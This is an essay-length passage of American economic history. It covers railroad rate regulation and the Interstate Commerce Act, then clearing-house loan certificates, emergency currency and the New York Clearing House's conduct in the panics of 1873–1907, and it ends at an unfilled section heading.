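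Shreveport competed with Dallas and Houston for the trade of east Texas, so it complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Commission ordered the railroads to stop discriminating against Shreveport, but they answered that they were only obeying Texas law. In 1914 the Supreme Court upheld the order and allowed the railroads to raise their rates within Texas to comply with it. The Court reasoned that when the same railroads carried both interstate and local traffic, Congress could not protect interstate trade without some control over local rates.

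The Texas rates discriminated by place, as the rates charged to merchants in Troy had, but this time a government was responsible. Texans elected their railroad commissioners, and nobody in Shreveport could vote for them. Shreveport's merchants found the commission's power as hard to escape as a railroad manager's, and they had not authorised either one. They got relief because a national body had authority over both Texas and the railroads.

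States had been favouring their own producers in this way since before the railroads. In 1841 Ohio raised its canal charges on New York salt to between two and four times the charge on Ohio salt, according to Maggor. In 1845 it set tolls that favoured flour over unground wheat, to help millers in Toledo compete with those in Buffalo and Rochester. Indiana in turn discouraged its farmers from sending grain to Ohio's mills. These disputes support Miller's fear in the *Wabash* case that states would regulate interstate trade in conflicting ways.

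### Whether the railroads wanted regulation

Some historians doubt that regulation was ever meant to restrain the railroads. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko argued that the companies wanted federal control because their own agreements to limit competition kept failing. The Mises Institute's *Regulating the Railroads*, by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, draws heavily on Kolko and collects much of the evidence. Albert Fink, who organised railroad pools, wrote in 1876 that the pools might need government authority to work. A vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told Congress in 1884 that most railroads would be "delighted" if a commission set rates that guaranteed them 6 percent dividends. Dozens of railroad men testified to a Senate committee in 1885, and all but one strongly endorsed at least the principle of federal regulation.

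The early Commission was also friendly to the companies. Its first chairman, Thomas Cooley, had been an arbitrator for Fink's pool. Another commissioner, Aldace Walker, resigned in 1889 to run a new association of western railroads. The Commission had encouraged the railroads to form the association to keep rates from falling.

Rothbard's account also contains good evidence against his conclusion. Above all, the railroads wanted Congress to make pools legal and enforceable, but the Act banned them and did not guarantee dividends. The association that Walker left the Commission to run collapsed in a rate war within months, and rates kept falling through the 1890s. If the railroads had captured the Commission, they gained little from it. Their testimony also came when some kind of law was likely, and a company may endorse regulation in principle to get a milder version.

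Share prices provide a test that does not depend on what managers told Congress. As the Act became more likely to pass, railroad shares should have risen relative to what they would otherwise have done if investors expected it to keep rates up, and fallen if they expected it to force rates down. In *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast combined this test with an analysis of congressional votes. They concluded that the Act was a compromise that helped railroads and short-haul shippers at the expense of long-haul shippers.

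That conclusion helps explain why, as Rothbard reports, many groups of merchants and farmers asked Congress in 1890 to repeal the rule against charging more for short hauls than for long ones. A railroad could obey the rule by lowering its short-haul rate or by raising its long-haul rate, and shippers who depended on cheap long hauls had reason to fear an increase. Share prices are limited evidence, however, because they reflect what investors expected in 1887, when nobody knew how the courts would read the Act, and because news of a bill can reach the market gradually.

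In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (1993), Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal studied House votes on railroad regulation from 1874 to 1887. They placed members on a scale based on their votes on all subjects, and found that this scale explained votes on railroads better than the economic interests of members' districts did. This finding counts against any account in which one industry or one group of shippers secured the law it wanted. It does not rule out economic interests, since these may have shaped members' general views.

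Kolko's claim is strongest for the Elkins Act, which protected railroads from their largest customers. It is much weaker for the laws of 1906 and 1910, which gave the Commission power to cut rates and block increases. Most railroads campaigned against the 1906 law.

### Rate regulation as industrial policy

Maggor thinks many westerners wanted the rule on long and short hauls because it would help them get factories. He thinks Kolko and his critics missed this because they mostly asked whether railroads or shippers gained. Cheap long hauls let eastern manufacturers sell in Iowa and Nebraska, while high local rates made it expensive for a western factory to bring in coal and send out its goods. In his view, the rule worked like a protective tariff for the West, since the Constitution barred ordinary tariffs between states.

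His evidence for the motive is testimony that the Senate committee heard before the Act passed. S. J. Loughran, a machinist and newspaperman in Des Moines, said eastern firms could ship machinery to almost any point in Iowa for less than Des Moines firms paid to ship it within the state. J. M. Joseph, an Iowa farmer, told the senators that the railroads' policy seemed to be "to keep us producers of raw material". He said high charges on coal hurt Iowans more than the cost of shipping out their grain. The committee recommended allowing lower rates for longer hauls, but Congress put the rule into the Act anyway.

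To show that the policy worked, Maggor compares the Midwest with Mexico, where American investors also built the main railroads and local producers made similar complaints. In 1885 the Mexican government sided with the railroads and approved rates that favoured long trips and full carloads. Between 1892 and 1898, domestic freight on the Mexican Central grew by 8 percent in tonnage and 98 percent in revenue, while international freight grew by 180 percent in tonnage and 55 percent in revenue. Revenue per ton therefore rose by about 83 percent on domestic freight and fell by about 45 percent on international freight. Mexico exported more minerals and imported more machinery, but its own manufacturers benefited little.

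The Midwest developed very differently. Its manufacturing employment rose from about 125,000 in 1860 to more than 1.1 million in 1900 and 2.2 million in 1920, and its share of the national total grew from 11 to 25 percent. Between 1860 and 1880, factory employment grew faster in the region's ninth to twentieth largest manufacturing cities (323 percent) than in the top eight (285 percent).

The testimony is convincing evidence that some westerners wanted rate regulation to protect local industry, but the comparison with Mexico is much weaker evidence that it did. Maggor offers no statistical test of how much regulation contributed, and the two places differed in many other ways, including the size of their home markets and the wealth of their farmers. The timing also weakens the case, because the smaller cities grew faster in a period that began eleven years before Illinois passed its first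 rate law and ended seven years before Congress acted. Midwestern industry also kept growing from 1897 to 1910, when the federal rule was nearly unenforceable.

Maggor could reply that states regulated local rates throughout the later period, and that western factories paid these rates on coal from their own states. The geographer David Meyer argues instead that midwestern factories had time to establish themselves before cheap transport exposed them to eastern competitors. A historian would need to test the two explanations by comparing towns that differed only in the rates their states allowed, to see whether those with lower local rates gained more factories.

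## How clearing-houses created emergency money

Congress and the courts argued over who could set freight rates, but no public body was responsible for supplying extra cash in a panic. Banks usually had to manage with the cash they had, and in the autumn of 1860 those in New York found a way to cover more payments with the same amount.

Abraham Lincoln's election that November had frightened lenders, and even some of the best firms could not borrow at 24 percent a year. Cannon (1910), in *Clearing-House Methods and Practices*, reprints the resolution that the New York Clearing House passed in response. A member bank could deposit securities or its customers' promissory notes with a committee and receive certificates for 75 percent of their value. For the next thirty days, the other members would accept these loan certificates instead of coin when settling each day's cheques. Businesses could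 soon borrow at 7 or 8 percent, which Cannon credits to the certificates. Cannon, a New York banker, chaired the committee that issued such certificates in 1907, so he was partly defending his own work.

### How a bank obtained and used certificates

New York's banks issued certificates again during the Civil War, and in 1873 other cities began to copy them. The procedure changed little:

1. The members voted that conditions were bad enough to justify an issue. They set up a loan committee, usually made up of five bank officers and the association's president.
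2. A bank that wanted certificates brought assets to the committee. These were mostly customers' promissory notes, along with some stocks and bonds.
3. The committee judged what the assets were worth and issued certificates for up to 75 percent of that value. It could demand more collateral later.
4. The bank used the certificates to pay some or all of what it owed at that day's clearing.
5. The banks that were owed money had to accept the certificates. They could keep them and earn interest, or pay their own debts with them at a later clearing.
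6. The borrowing bank paid the interest, usually 6 or 7 percent a year in New York, and the clearing-house passed it on to whichever banks held the certificates.
7. When the borrower had enough cash, it redeemed the certificates and got its collateral back.

In a panic the committee met every day, after the banks had exchanged cheques but before they settled, so each bank already knew how much it owed (Hoag 2016, *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*). Each certificate carried the borrower's name, and to redeem its certificates the borrower had to recover them from whichever banks held them. The borrower announced a date after which they would earn no more interest, which gave the holders a reason to give them up. Hoag thinks the holders then probably sent them through the clearing like cheques, but he found no record that shows whether they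 did.

Clearing-houses set the interest rate to make certificates too expensive to keep once a panic had passed. *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort* (Tallman and Moen, 2007) reports that in 1907 the New York clearing-house also charged penalty rates that rose the longer a bank took to repay.

### A bank that owes $1,000,000

Suppose a bank has $2,000,000 in cash and owes $1,000,000 at the clearing-house. It takes $1,333,333 of its customers' promissory notes to the loan committee, which accepts them at that value and issues certificates for 75 percent of it, or $1,000,000. The bank pays what it owes with the certificates and keeps its cash for depositors' withdrawals.

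The table compares this with an ordinary cash payment, on the assumption that one other bank receives the whole amount. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Paying bank, using cash | Paying bank, using certificates | Receiving bank, paid in cash | Receiving bank, paid in certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Loans and securities | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Certificates held | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
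| **Total assets** | **9** | **10** | **11** | **11** |
| Deposits | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Owed on certificates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total liabilities and capital** | **9** | **10** | **11** | **11** |
| Cash as a share of deposits | 12.5% | 25% | 30% | 20% |

If the bank paid in cash, its reserve would fall to 12.5 percent, half of what the law required in New York, and it would have to call in loans just when every other bank was doing the same. Paying with certificates would keep its reserve at the required 25 percent, so it would not need to call in loans.

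The receiving bank is worse off, at least for the moment. It expected $3,000,000 in cash and has only $2,000,000, which is below the legal minimum. The certificates do not make up the difference, because Hoag, like Tallman and Moen, concludes that they did not count as legal reserves. The two banks together hold $4,000,000 in cash whichever way the debt is paid. A certificate therefore adds no cash to the banking system, but lets the paying bank keep cash that the receiving bank would otherwise have collected.

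If the bank redeems its certificates after 60 days, it owes $10,000 in interest at 6 percent, counting a year as 360 days. The receiving bank gets all the interest if it keeps the certificates. If it passes them to a third bank after 20 days, it gets $3,333 and the third bank gets $6,667. The borrowing bank still earns interest on the notes it pledged, and a return of 4.5 percent on them would cover the $10,000. In 1890 New York added a commission of a quarter of one percent for every thirty days, which would have raised the cost to $15,000.

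### Who made the loan

Cannon saw certificates as joint loans from the associated banks to one member. Hoag disagrees, because the clearing-house had almost no money of its own and did not keep the interest. The lender was the bank that held the certificate, since it had gone without cash and received interest for doing so.

The distinction matters when historians use certificates to identify troubled banks. A bank that took out $500,000 of its own certificates and received $800,000 of other banks' certificates at the clearing would appear in the records as a borrower, although it was lending more than it borrowed. Hoag found that about a quarter of the borrowing banks in 1884 and 1893 were in this position.

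Because a bank that took out certificates might look weak, healthy banks could also borrow to protect weaker ones. Cannon says that until 1907 nearly every New York member took certificates whenever any did, but he overstates. Only 20 of the 63 members did so in 1884, according to Yale New Bagehot, and six of those took 89 percent of the total. Moen and Tallman (2013), in *Close but Not a Central Bank*, likewise conclude from records of individual banks that the members probably did not fight panics as a united group.

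Hoag acknowledges one large exception to his comparison with an ordinary loan between banks. Unlike an ordinary lender, who can refuse, a member that was owed money at the clearing had to accept certificates from a bank it might never have chosen to lend to, at an interest rate it had not negotiated. According to Cannon, the association once suspended a member for more than three months for refusing to share the burden.

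The association's members had to accept the certificates, much as creditors must accept legal tender, but no one else did. The 1860 agreement bound every member once three-quarters of them approved it, and the votes to issue certificates in 1884 and 1890 were unanimous. Depositors and country banks had no vote, although they could lose access to their money if the plan failed.

### What the members guaranteed

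If a borrowing bank failed, the committee could sell its collateral. If the collateral in the example brought in only $800,000 and the failed bank could pay nothing more, the other members would share the remaining $200,000 in proportion to their capital and surplus (retained profits). A bank with 5 percent of the total would pay $10,000. In 1890, Boston instead divided losses according to how much business each bank had sent through the clearing-house the year before.

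This guarantee covered only the certificates. The economist Gary Gorton has argued that in a panic the members in effect became a single large bank. Hoag replies that a single bank would have been liable for all its deposits, and he found no evidence that the members promised to pay one another's depositors.

The guarantee did not ensure prompt payment either. New York's Metropolitan National Bank failed in November 1884 with more than $5 million of its certificates unredeemed. Much of the collateral was hard-to-sell railroad bonds, and the committee was still waiting for a better price in September 1885. The last certificates were not retired until September 1886. Hoag found nothing in the association's minutes to show that it had collected money from the members to repay the holders sooner, and he suspects that the holders did not receive interest on time either. They were probably safe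 from a large final loss, but they could not use some of their money for nearly two years.

### New York's six issues after the Civil War

| Year | Certificates issued | From first issue to last retirement | Did banks suspend payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | $26.6 million | September 22, 1873 – January 14, 1874 | Yes |
| 1884 | $24.9 million | May 15, 1884 – September 23, 1886 | No |
| 1890 | $16.6 million | November 12, 1890 – February 7, 1891 | No |
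| 1893 | $41.5 million | June 21 – November 1, 1893 | Yes |
| 1907 | about $101 million | October 26, 1907 – March 28, 1908 | Yes |
| 1914 | about $125 million | August 3 – November 28, 1914 | No |

The period for 1884 is long only because of the Metropolitan, since every other borrower had redeemed its certificates by July 1 of that year. Cannon gives the final date as September 23, 1884, but the correct year is 1886.

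Tallman and Moen put the 1907 issue of clearing-house certificates at a little over $80 million. In a press report reproduced in *New York Clearing House (New York, NY)*, the association's president, Alexander Gilbert, explained that banks had put only $74 million of them into use. Certificates that a bank took out but left in its vault had no effect on anyone else, and the bank paid the interest on them to itself.

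Banks suspend payments when they refuse or restrict the exchange of deposits for cash while continuing their other business. They did so in half of these cases, so certificates did not always prevent suspension. The federal Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, thought the timing was important. He contrasted 1884, when the association acted while runs had affected only three of its members, with 1873, when certificates had failed to restore confidence. But the 1884 panic was also smaller to begin with, so the table does not show how much acting early helped. In 1914, when war in Europe set off the panic, national banks could also issue emergency notes under the Aldrich–Vreeland Act.

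### Why the banks pooled their cash in 1873 and then stopped

The receiving bank in the example might also have to pay depositors at its counter, which it could not do with certificates. In 1860 New York's banks dealt with this by treating all their coin as "a common fund for mutual aid and protection", which the loan committee could move from one bank to another. The members made a similar arrangement in 1873 and let the association's officers decide where their reserves should go.

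Pooling goes much further than issuing certificates. A member that accepts a certificate gives up cash it was about to receive, but under pooling the committee can also take cash already in the member's vault. Suppose two banks each have $10 million in deposits. One has kept $3 million in cash, while the other has lent more freely and has only $1 million. The committee can move $1 million from the first to the second, leaving each with $2 million. This may save the second bank and prevent a run on both.

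The more cautious bank has reason to resent the transfer. It earned less in good years because it lent less, and it then had to rescue a competitor that had earned more. If it expects to do the same in the next panic, it has less reason to keep so much cash, and the pool will have less to share.

The economist O. M. W. Sprague, whose explanation Hoag summarises, thought this unfairness was one reason the New York banks never pooled their reserves again. He also found that some banks had got around the agreement in 1873 by accepting customers' cash as special deposits, which the committee did not control and the banks did not have to share.

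Pooling cash did not stop the banks from suspending payments in 1873. But without a pool in later panics, the association could not move cash from a bank that was hoarding it to one that was running out. It could still require the hoarding bank to accept the other bank's certificates.

### Small notes for the public

A New York loan certificate was no use to a depositor who wanted coin or banknotes. The certificates came in large denominations, and the association did not allow members to use them outside the clearing. In 1893 it threatened to fine members $100 for each violation, and they could also lose their membership.

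During a suspension, people could still write cheques, and banks could lend more. A borrower who received a $100 loan could not demand it in cash, so he spent it by cheque. If the cheques that each bank's borrowers wrote balanced, nobody needed cash. In Cincinnati in 1873, the banks agreed to stop paying out currency except in small sums. Instead, they would certify cheques, promising that the money was there, but make them payable only through the clearing-house.

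This was little help to a factory owner who had to pay two hundred workers on Saturday. He could buy cash from a broker at a currency premium (at 3 percent, for example, $1,000 in notes would cost a cheque for $1,030), or he could pay his workers in something other than cash.

In 1893 some clearing-houses, mostly in the South, began to issue certificates small enough for wages and shopping. The Society of Paper Money Collectors' *The Rise of the Clearinghouse Certificate* describes how this practice spread across the country in 1907. A local bank pledged assets with the clearing-house, as in New York, but received small notes and gave them to employers and other customers. Workers spent the notes in shops, and shopkeepers deposited them in their own banks, which presented them at the clearing-house. Holders could not demand cash for the notes at any point.

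Most of the notes were for between 25 cents and $20, according to SPMC's *Panic Scrip Issues of 1893, 1907 and 1914*. One from Portland, Oregon, was marked as backed by wheat, canned fish and lumber. Willacoochee, Georgia, set up a clearing-house although it had only one bank and so nothing to clear. Timberlake (2014), in *Clearing House Currency*, cites this as an example of how clearing-houses had gone from settling debts between banks to providing local money.

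A. Piatt Andrew, an economist at Harvard, tried to measure these substitutes in a survey that he published in 1908. He counted about $334 million of them in the panic of 1907:

| Type of substitute | Amount |
|---|---|
| Large certificates for settlements between banks | $238 million |
| Small certificates for the public | $23 million |
| Clearing-house cheques | $12 million |
| Cashiers' cheques, which a bank draws on itself | $14 million |
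| Employers' pay cheques | $47 million |

About 70 percent of the total was used only between banks. The rest, about $96 million, was paper that ordinary people might have to accept, and private employers issued nearly half of that. Andrew's figures are probably too low, since he concentrated on the larger cities and much of this paper came from small towns. The clearing-houses in New York, Boston and Philadelphia issued no small notes to the public, even in 1907.

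Bodin would have seen small notes as a much closer imitation of the sovereign's power to coin money than New York's certificates. The New York banks had voted for their certificates, but a worker paid in small notes had no such vote. He could legally insist on real money, but if his employer's bank had none available, he might have to take the notes or wait for his wages.

### What control over the volume of currency could mean

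Each dollar of certificates used at the clearing left a dollar of cash free for something else. Cannon meant this when he wrote that certificates expanded the volume of currency, "to all intents and purposes", by the full amount issued. His statement is not literally true of New York, where issuing certificates did not change the amount of coin and notes.

A clearing-house most directly controlled the supply of things its members could use to pay one another. Its committee decided whether to accept a bank's collateral and how much to issue against it, although it could not make a bank apply. One certificate could settle many debts. Boston issued $11.6 million of certificates in 1893, and its banks used them to settle $43.1 million of balances, so each certificate changed hands nearly four times on average. Certificates still settled only 38 percent of what the banks owed one another.

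The New York Clearing House had much less control over coin and notes in the hands of the public, and it could not create any. It could coordinate a suspension, which kept cash in the vaults, and it could reduce the cash tied up in settlements. To get more, the country had to import gold. Tallman and Moen therefore call the certificates of 1907 "bridge loans", because they helped the large New York banks pay for gold that took weeks to arrive. Total gold imports did not match the amount of certificates outstanding until late December, about two months after the first issue. Conditions returned to normal only after gold imports had passed $100 million.

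Most spending by value was by cheque, so the amount of bank deposits mattered more than that of cash. Banks create deposits when they lend. In a panic, a bank that made a new loan risked losing cash when the borrower's cheques were deposited at other banks. Certificates reduced that risk, but the association could not easily make its members lend. Hoag compared the loans and investments of 64 New York members in December 1892 and autumn 1893. Eleven banks had increased them, 53 had cut them, and the total had fallen from about $441 million to $395 million. It might have fallen further without certificates, but a body with firm control over the money supply would hardly have chosen a drop of more than 10 percent.

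In New York, "control over the volume of currency" can therefore mean the power to decide how much of a cash substitute member banks had to accept from one another. In towns where clearing-houses issued small notes, it also included the power to add to the money people used in shops. Neither kind of clearing-house could set the total amount of money in the country.

### Why the government did not collect its tax

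The clearing-houses did not pay the 10 percent federal tax on these certificates. That tax had driven out state banknotes, and in 1875 Congress had extended it to notes that other private firms and associations put into circulation. On the $1,000,000 of certificates in the example, it would have come to $100,000, ten times the interest for 60 days.

The best defence of large certificates was that they did not circulate. James Eckels, the Comptroller of the Currency in 1893, called them "due bills", simple acknowledgements of a debt between banks. Timberlake reports that a judge agreed they were not money.

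Cannon also offered a weaker defence. The National Bank Act of 1864 treated "clearing-house certificates" as lawful money, and he thought this included loan certificates. But the act describes certificates that represent coin or lawful money on deposit. The New York Clearing House issued these every day so that clerks did not have to carry gold through the streets. Loan certificates, however, represented promissory notes and bonds. Hoag reads the act this narrowly, and its wording supports him.

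Neither defence works for notes that people spent in shops. A. Barton Hepburn, another former Comptroller, concluded that all the substitutes of 1893 were illegal except the large certificates. He still thought the government "wisely forbore to prosecute", because the notes had helped to move the crops and keep businesses running, and nobody had lost money on them. Andrew similarly called the substitutes of 1907 "an inconvertible paper money issued without the sanction of law" but thought they had prevented a great many bankruptcies.

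Collecting the tax during a panic would have removed many of the notes employers were using to pay wages, and the government had little to replace them with. By the end of the panic, the notes were already disappearing, and prosecutors would have been punishing banks for something most people thought had helped.

Timberlake, who preferred private clearing-houses to the Federal Reserve, concludes that the law was at fault and that Congress should have let banks issue whatever their customers would accept. The absence of losses partly supports him, but these notes lasted for months at most, had collateral behind them and came from banks that expected to be held accountable by their neighbours. Their record is weaker evidence of how private notes would have performed if banks could have issued them in good times as well as bad.

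Officials could have challenged the clearing-houses' small notes in 1893 but chose not to, so bankers had good reason to expect the same treatment in 1907. Yet the clearing-houses had no licence to issue money, a power Congress had tried to tax out of existence, and no rules governed how much they could issue. Congress did not provide a lawful form of emergency currency until 1908.

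## How far the New York Clearing House acted as a central bank, and what replaced it

When a bank ran short of cash in a panic, somebody had to judge whether it was sound enough to save. In London, the Bank of England could do this. In New York, a committee of bankers judged their own competitors and also decided how much to tell depositors. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) quotes the manager of the New York Clearing House, who recalled a bank president claiming during the panic of 1884 that the Clearing House had more influence in the United States than the Bank of England had in Britain.

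### How the association inspected its members

A bank could choose whether to join the association, but leaving was dangerous. Under an 1884 amendment to the association's constitution, the Clearing House Committee could examine any member at any time and demand securities to cover what the bank might owe. If the committee found a bank badly run, it decided what had to change, and the bank had to comply or leave. The banking writer Albert Bolles explained in 1903 that no bank wanted to leave, because everyone would take its departure as proof that it no longer deserved credit, and the effect would be much the same as closing.

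In Chicago and St. Louis, a clearing-house examiner arrived without notice and could demand any book or paper. He checked whether the cash was there, how many loans were overdue, what the directors had borrowed and whether the bank valued its bonds above the market price. Gordon Smith, a clearing-house examiner in Minneapolis, thought that clearing-house examiners could do this work better than government examiners. He was praising his own profession, but the advantage he described was real. A firm might borrow from several banks at once, each of which thought its own loan was safe, and only someone who knew all the banks would notice that the total was too large.

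The committee kept its findings private. On November 14, 1881, after rumours about the Tradesmen's National Bank, it examined the bank and told the newspapers that it was "entirely sound", and the rumours stopped. Five days later, the committee's minutes recorded that it had found many of the bank's assets weak. The bank had also lent too much to its own officers and against its own shares, and the committee had warned the officers that disaster would follow unless they reformed. The bank may well have been solvent that week, but depositors would have wanted to know about these problems when deciding whether to leave their money there.

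### What depositors could find out in a panic

New York law had required the city's banks to publish weekly statements since the 1850s, and the Clearing House's constitution required each member to supply one. In every panic from 1873 to 1907, the Clearing House stopped publishing each bank's figures and released only totals for all its members. In 1884 it did so for just one week, but in the severe panics it did not publish individual figures again until a month or two after banks had resumed paying cash.

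The association wanted to stop depositors from running on the weakest bank, then the next weakest, and so on. It kept secret which banks had taken out loan certificates, which members accepted from one another in place of cash. Gorton and Tallman think this secrecy was essential, and point out that in 2008 the Federal Reserve also lent to banks without naming them.

The panic of 1890 is a partial exception. Newspapers named three banks that had received certificates and printed the amounts, and the public seems to have taken the news as a sign that help had arrived. The state closed one of the three, but no general run followed. That panic was mild, so it does not show that openness would have worked in 1873 or 1907. Either way, a private committee decided when the public would stop receiving information it was legally entitled to, and nobody outside the association had a say.

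### Power over banks that never joined

Banks outside the association usually cleared their cheques through a member that acted as their agent, so the committee could seriously harm them even though it had no formal authority over them.

In May 1893 the Seaboard National Bank, a Clearing House member, announced that it would no longer clear for the National Bank of Deposit, which had been losing deposits. The Clearing House Committee visited the National Bank of Deposit that afternoon, spent two hours examining its assets and recommended that it close, although the committee expected depositors to be repaid in full. In 1907, according to Tallman, the association ordered a member to stop clearing for the Hamilton Bank, which then failed. In both cases the members had a good reason, since a member that cleared for another bank could lose money if that bank collapsed. But neither outside bank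 had agreed to the association's rules, and losing its clearing agent could frighten away a bank's remaining depositors.

### October 1907

The panic of 1907 began after an attempt to corner the shares of a copper company collapsed in mid-October. In a corner, a speculator buys up so many shares that people who have promised to deliver some must pay whatever he asks. F. Augustus Heinze, a copper magnate who ran the Mercantile National Bank, was involved in the attempt. When it failed, depositors began to withdraw their money from the banks connected with him and his associates Charles Morse and E. R. Thomas. These banks held $71 million in deposits, including $56 million in five members of the Clearing House.

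A committee of the association examined the Mercantile after it closed on October 17 and announced at midnight that it was solvent. The next day nine banks put up $200,000 each to help it. In return, the Clearing House Committee asked every director to resign, including some it considered "eminently qualified", so that the new president would have a free hand. Heinze and Morse had to give up their banking interests. A representative of the association at first said publicly that its help was temporary and that it would not pay off the Mercantile's depositors, but by October 21 the association had announced that all the members under suspicion were solvent and would get support.

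The next run was on the Knickerbocker Trust Company, whose president, Charles Barney, had business ties to Morse. Trust companies held state charters and took deposits much as banks did, but they could also buy shares and land, which national banks could not. By 1907 they held nearly a third of the deposits in New York City. The association had offered them membership in 1903 if they kept cash equal to 10 percent of their deposits. This was less than half of what national banks had to keep, but the trust companies thought membership was not worth the cost.

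The Knickerbocker was outside the association when its depositors began to withdraw their money. The National Bank of Commerce, its clearing agent, covered the withdrawals for a few days and then asked the association to lend to it. The association refused, saying in effect that its resources were for its members. On October 21 the National Bank of Commerce announced that it would stop clearing for the Knickerbocker. It had a strong reason to stop: if the trust company closed owing it money, the bank would have to wait for repayment alongside the ordinary depositors. The Knickerbocker closed the next day. Tallman finds no clear evidence that it was insolvent or that it had taken part in Heinze's scheme.

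Sprague, who wrote the best-known early history of these panics, considered the refusal a serious mistake, as does the historian Elmus Wicker. The refusal can be defended as fair, because members had given up income for years by holding more cash and the trust companies had declined to share that burden. But it did little to protect the members. Trust companies, like the large banks, lent heavily to stockbrokers, and when they called in those loans, the collateral behind the banks' own loans lost value too.

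### Morgan's pools and the Treasury's deposits

While the association stood aside, J. P. Morgan organised help for the other trust companies. Morgan was the country's leading private banker and held no public office. He would have a company's books examined, then decide whether it deserved a loan and persuade other bankers to contribute.

The Trust Company of America was the main test. Morgan's firm agreed to lend it $1 million after hearing that a state examiner had found its loans in order. Depositors then took out about $13 million in one day and another $9 million on October 24. National City Bank and First National Bank lent $2.5 million, a group of trust companies lent $8.5 million, and Morgan's firm and three national banks lent another $1.5 million. These loans were not enough, and on November 2, after another examination, the trust companies agreed to provide $15 million more. The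 runs died down two days later.

On October 24 Morgan and the Clearing House banks also had to find money for stockbrokers, or the exchange might have had to close. Brokers were paying around 50 percent a year for overnight loans that week, and often could not get one even at that rate. Tallman calls these pools "inefficient and clumsy". Each had to be negotiated from scratch while depositors stood in line, and each depended on whether Morgan could persuade the others to contribute.

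The Treasury announced $25 million in new deposits of public money in New York, later raised to $35 million, and most of this went towards helping the trust companies. But it could deposit only what it had, and by October 25 it had almost nothing left to spare. The deposits went into national banks, so bankers decided who would borrow the money.

On Saturday, October 26, four days after the Knickerbocker closed, the association authorised loan certificates and its members began to restrict cash withdrawals. Morgan had resisted issuing certificates earlier because he feared that depositors would take them as a sign of weakness. Sprague thought the delay was the association's worst error of the panic. He argued that the banks could have avoided suspending payments if they had issued certificates as soon as the runs on trust companies started.

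### Whether the banks needed to suspend

Sprague's other complaint was that New York's banks suspended while they still had plenty of cash. The weekly figures that Tallman and Moen use support him up to a point. In the week of the Knickerbocker's failure, the members' reserves fell by only about $12 million, from $267 million on October 19 to $254.7 million on October 26. They fell by another $30 million in the week after the banks suspended.

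At the lowest point, on November 23, the members still had $216 million in cash. This was $54 million less than the law required, which implies that they held about 20 cents for every dollar of deposits instead of 25. A reserve that a bank may never touch is of little use in an emergency, and Sprague wanted the banks to pay it out.

But the total doesn't show how the cash was distributed. Suppose ten banks of equal size hold average reserves of 20 percent, and one has only 5. That bank may have to stop paying depositors while the other nine still have enough cash, and once it stops, depositors will rush to withdraw from the rest. Sprague himself explained the suspension of 1893 this way. In 1873 the association had dealt with the problem by letting its officers move cash between banks, but the members would no longer agree to that. Part of the case against them is therefore that they had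 given up the arrangement that would have let them use their reserves. And since the association had stopped publishing each bank's figures, outsiders could not tell whether any large bank was close to running out of cash.

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz defended suspension as a reasonable way to limit the drain on reserves, while Wicker agrees with Sprague that it was unnecessary. According to *Close but Not a Central Bank*, the large New York banks kept sending cash to country banks during suspensions, so individual depositors suffered most. This made business sense because the New York banks wanted to keep the country banks as customers. A public official might have divided the cash the same way, but would have had to explain the decision.

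It is unclear who decided to restrict withdrawals. Tallman writes that the members agreed to do so on October 26, but Gorton and Tallman write that the association never organised or announced a suspension in this period. Both could be true if the bankers reached an understanding and said nothing publicly. They had good reason to be discreet, because suspension was never legal, although officials never enforced the law against it.

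### What the price of cash measured

During a suspension, people could still buy cash with certified cheques by paying the currency premium. Gorton and Tallman put the highest premium in each of the three severe panics at about 5 percent. Tallman and Moen give a range of 2.5 to 4 percent for the worst week of 1907.

Gorton and Tallman use this premium to explain how panics ended. In their account, the association hid the condition of individual banks, so depositors could judge only whether the banks as a group were sound, and the premium reflected the market's judgment. It started high, fell as confidence returned and reached zero before the banks resumed cash payments. They calculate that at its highest it implied an 80 percent chance that the whole system would default.

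That figure is hard to accept because a discount of about 5 percent on a cheque has many possible explanations. It is consistent with an 80 percent chance of losing 6 percent of the money, or a 10 percent chance of losing half. It could also arise without any fear of loss, since a factory owner who needs notes for Saturday's wages may pay 5 percent extra for them even if he is certain that his cheque will be good in a month.

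Their statistical test does not separate fear from scarcity either. They compared weekly changes in the premium with weekly changes in the members' cash over 22 weeks from the three severe panics, and found that the premium fell when cash rose. That could have happened because the new cash reassured depositors or because cash became easier to get.

The premium on cash helped to end the shortage by making it profitable to import gold from Europe. In normal times a British pound bought gold worth about $4.87 in the United States, and shipping cost roughly 3 cents, so a banker who paid $4.87 for the pound would lose money. With a 4 percent premium, he could exchange the same gold in New York for cheques worth $5.06, which left about 16 cents after shipping. A central bank usually attracts gold by raising its interest rate, but New York's banks did so by refusing to pay out cash to their depositors,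 which pushed up its price.

### The case for calling it a central bank

Richard Timberlake and Gary Gorton both argued in the 1980s that clearing-houses had become private central banks. Gorton and Tallman develop the argument by comparing the association with the American government in the crisis of 2007–08:

| What the government did in 2007–08 | What the association did |
|---|---|
| Lent to banks without naming them | Kept the names of certificate borrowers secret |
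| Banned short sales of financial shares, which might have exposed weak firms | Stopped publishing individual banks' figures |
| Tested large banks and published summaries | Examined suspected banks and announced that they were sound |
| Rescued some failing firms | Organised loans to troubled members |

The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates almost to zero, which the association could not do. By Gorton and Tallman's count, only five members failed during or soon after the five panics from 1873 to 1907, none of them in 1873 or 1893. That is a good record for the members, although the association chose which banks to admit and could drop a doubtful one.

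Most of the objections concern the certificates. Christopher Hoag argues that they were loans from one bank to another. If so, the association was only arranging the terms, and New York's depositors could not use the certificates as cash. *Close but Not a Central Bank* adds that the association was passive, since it had to wait for banks to apply. A central bank can buy bonds with money it creates, whether or not any particular bank wants a loan. Because members shared any losses on the certificates, they may also have had reason to limit the total just when the public needed more.

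Both sides describe the association fairly accurately, but they focus on different functions. It did much of what a central bank does in inspecting banks and controlling information, and it could sometimes be harsher, as it was with the Mercantile's directors. But it could not create cash when the economy needed more in November 1907.

### What the six largest banks did in 1907

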